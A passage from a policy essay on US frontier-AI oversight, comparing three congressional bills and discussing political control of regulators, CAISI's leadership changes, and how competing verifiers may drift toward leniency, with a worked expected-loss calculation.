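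Whether expiry dates help or harm the public depends on who has to ask for renewal. By Olson's reasoning, industry will turn up to renew something it values, but the public often will not. Expiry dates therefore suit privileges better than protections, since developers could get rid of a safety test that lapsed automatically by doing nothing. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft law would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Developers would have had to return and argue their case. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and make AI companies renew a federal charter every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

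### When politicians control the supervisor

A president can also use all of these powers to reward friends or punish critics. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. A 1935 Supreme Court ruling had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners from dismissal without good cause. Slaughter challenged her dismissal, and Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He concludes that a supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power whichever agency Congress chooses, so Congress should choose one for its expertise.

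CAISI shows that such an office can be unstable even without a change of president. The administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, over his past job at Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Kahn reports that some believed the centre had lost influence during fights within the administration over who should lead on AI.

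Burns may have been replaced as a precaution against industry influence, or to punish a company that had fallen out with the White House. A written rule barring recent employees of every developer for a set period would have made the reason clear, but it would also have excluded many of the people who know how to test these models.

The June draft law would have made CAISI permanent, but the Commerce Secretary would still have appointed its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre would have gained money and legal status without becoming more independent.

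Officials can also act against a company when no AI regulator exists. According to the legal research group LawAI, the Commerce Department used powers not designed for frontier AI when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and it gave the company no due process. LawAI takes no position on whether the decision was wise. The case is an argument for creating a regulator, because a regulator with defined powers might be easier to challenge than officials who improvise.

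Thomas would guard against political control by giving the SRO a board whose members the president could not remove. He would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require public comment on its requests, and make it give reasons that a court could review. These limits would help, but the board's protection is less certain than he suggests. Congress set up the accounting oversight board as a private non-profit too, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and left the SEC free to dismiss its members at will. The SEC replaced that board's chair after the White House changed parties in 2021, and again in 2025. Thomas's board would have a stronger claim to independence, because the supervisor could veto its members but not appoint them.

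Political abuse could do the most damage through emergency powers, because a delay of a few weeks can make a developer lose its lead. One compromise would be to let emergency orders take effect at once but end after two weeks unless a judge extends them. Officials could then stop a dangerous model quickly, but they could not delay a critic's product for long without producing evidence.

### Three bills in Congress

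*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals now before Congress that would create a federal regulator instead of an SRO. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer; the only bipartisan one of the three | Senator Schiff | Trahan, in a revision of a bipartisan bill |
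| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who picks the tester | The government | Not reported | The developer, from a licensed list, in the June draft |
| Who pays the tester | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently the developer, in the June draft |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, in the July version |
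| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval needed before release | No |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft law, which said large developers "must retain" a licensed verification organisation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that the verifier would judge both whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety plan was good enough. The second judgement leaves a lot of room for leniency. If the developer can also choose and replace the verifier, this bill has the clearest version of the Gujarat problem. Licensing helps only if the regulator repeats some of the tests and withdraws licences from verifiers that get them wrong.

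The FRONTIER Act also does the least to tie a bad result to a remedy. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Without binding standards, a verifier that found a serious but less urgent fault might have nothing to enforce. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

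The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem of hired testers because the evaluators would work for the government. But they would work inside the companies and could come to think like the people around them. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision and found its staff too deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators to a new company every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would need time to learn each company's systems. Amodei has also proposed evaluators with "employee-like access", but his would be independent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

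The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, so inaction by officials would stop a release, whereas it would let the release go ahead if they only had the power to block it. A licensing system is therefore safer if the regulator is too close to industry, but more dangerous if a president wants to hurt a particular company. A deadline for decisions and written reasons for refusals would limit this misuse.

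State laws offer some protection if the federal regulator fails. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's November revision would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If stricter state laws remain in force, a company that captured the federal regulator would still have to comply with the laws of California and New York.

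Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Until the rest of the act takes effect, the auditors that companies hire under the accord may be the main outside check on many models.

### Should verifiers compete?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would specify the results it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers who opted in to a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wrote this before he joined OpenAI.

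Competition among verifiers has advantages. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and several verifiers would try more methods than one agency. A company would also have to capture several bodies instead of one. But companies might choose the verifier that is easiest to satisfy.

Whether they would depends on what a missed fault costs them. Write f for the chance that a model has a serious fault, c for the share of faults the verifier catches, D for the developer's cost when the verifier catches one, and L for its cost when the fault reaches the public. The developer expects to lose

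f × [c × D + (1 − c) × L]

A stricter verifier catches a larger share of faults, c, which helps the developer only if a released fault costs it more (L) than a caught one (D). Suppose the chance of a fault, f, is 20% and D is $50 million. If a released fault costs the developer $100 million in damages and lost customers, its expected loss is $11 million with a verifier that catches 90% of faults and $16 million with one that catches 40%, so it will want the stricter verifier. If a released fault costs it only $10 million, its expected loss is $9.2 million with the stricter verifier and $5.2 million with the more lenient one, so it will want the lenient one.

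Ball's incentive for developers to join the system is protection from lawsuits, which lowers L and so weakens their reason to choose a strict verifier. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards. A strong safeguard would be to cancel the legal protection of every client when a verifier loses its licence. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless verifiers, although the government might hesitate to punish the whole industry at once.

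Evidence from car inspections supports the worry. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied millions of these tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Drivers suffer almost none of the harm from their own pollution, so L is close to zero for them. AI developers have more to lose from a public disaster, but far less to lose from harm that nobody can trace to their model.

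A regulator could keep most of the benefits of competition by choosing the verifier itself. It could license several, let each develop its own methods, and assign more work to those whose findings held up when others repeated the tests. This would reward verifiers for accuracy rather than for pleasing developers. With perhaps four verifiers and five developers, the same people would still meet often, so the regulator should also stop verifiers from selling other services to the companies they test. American law has restricted accounting firms in this way since 2002.
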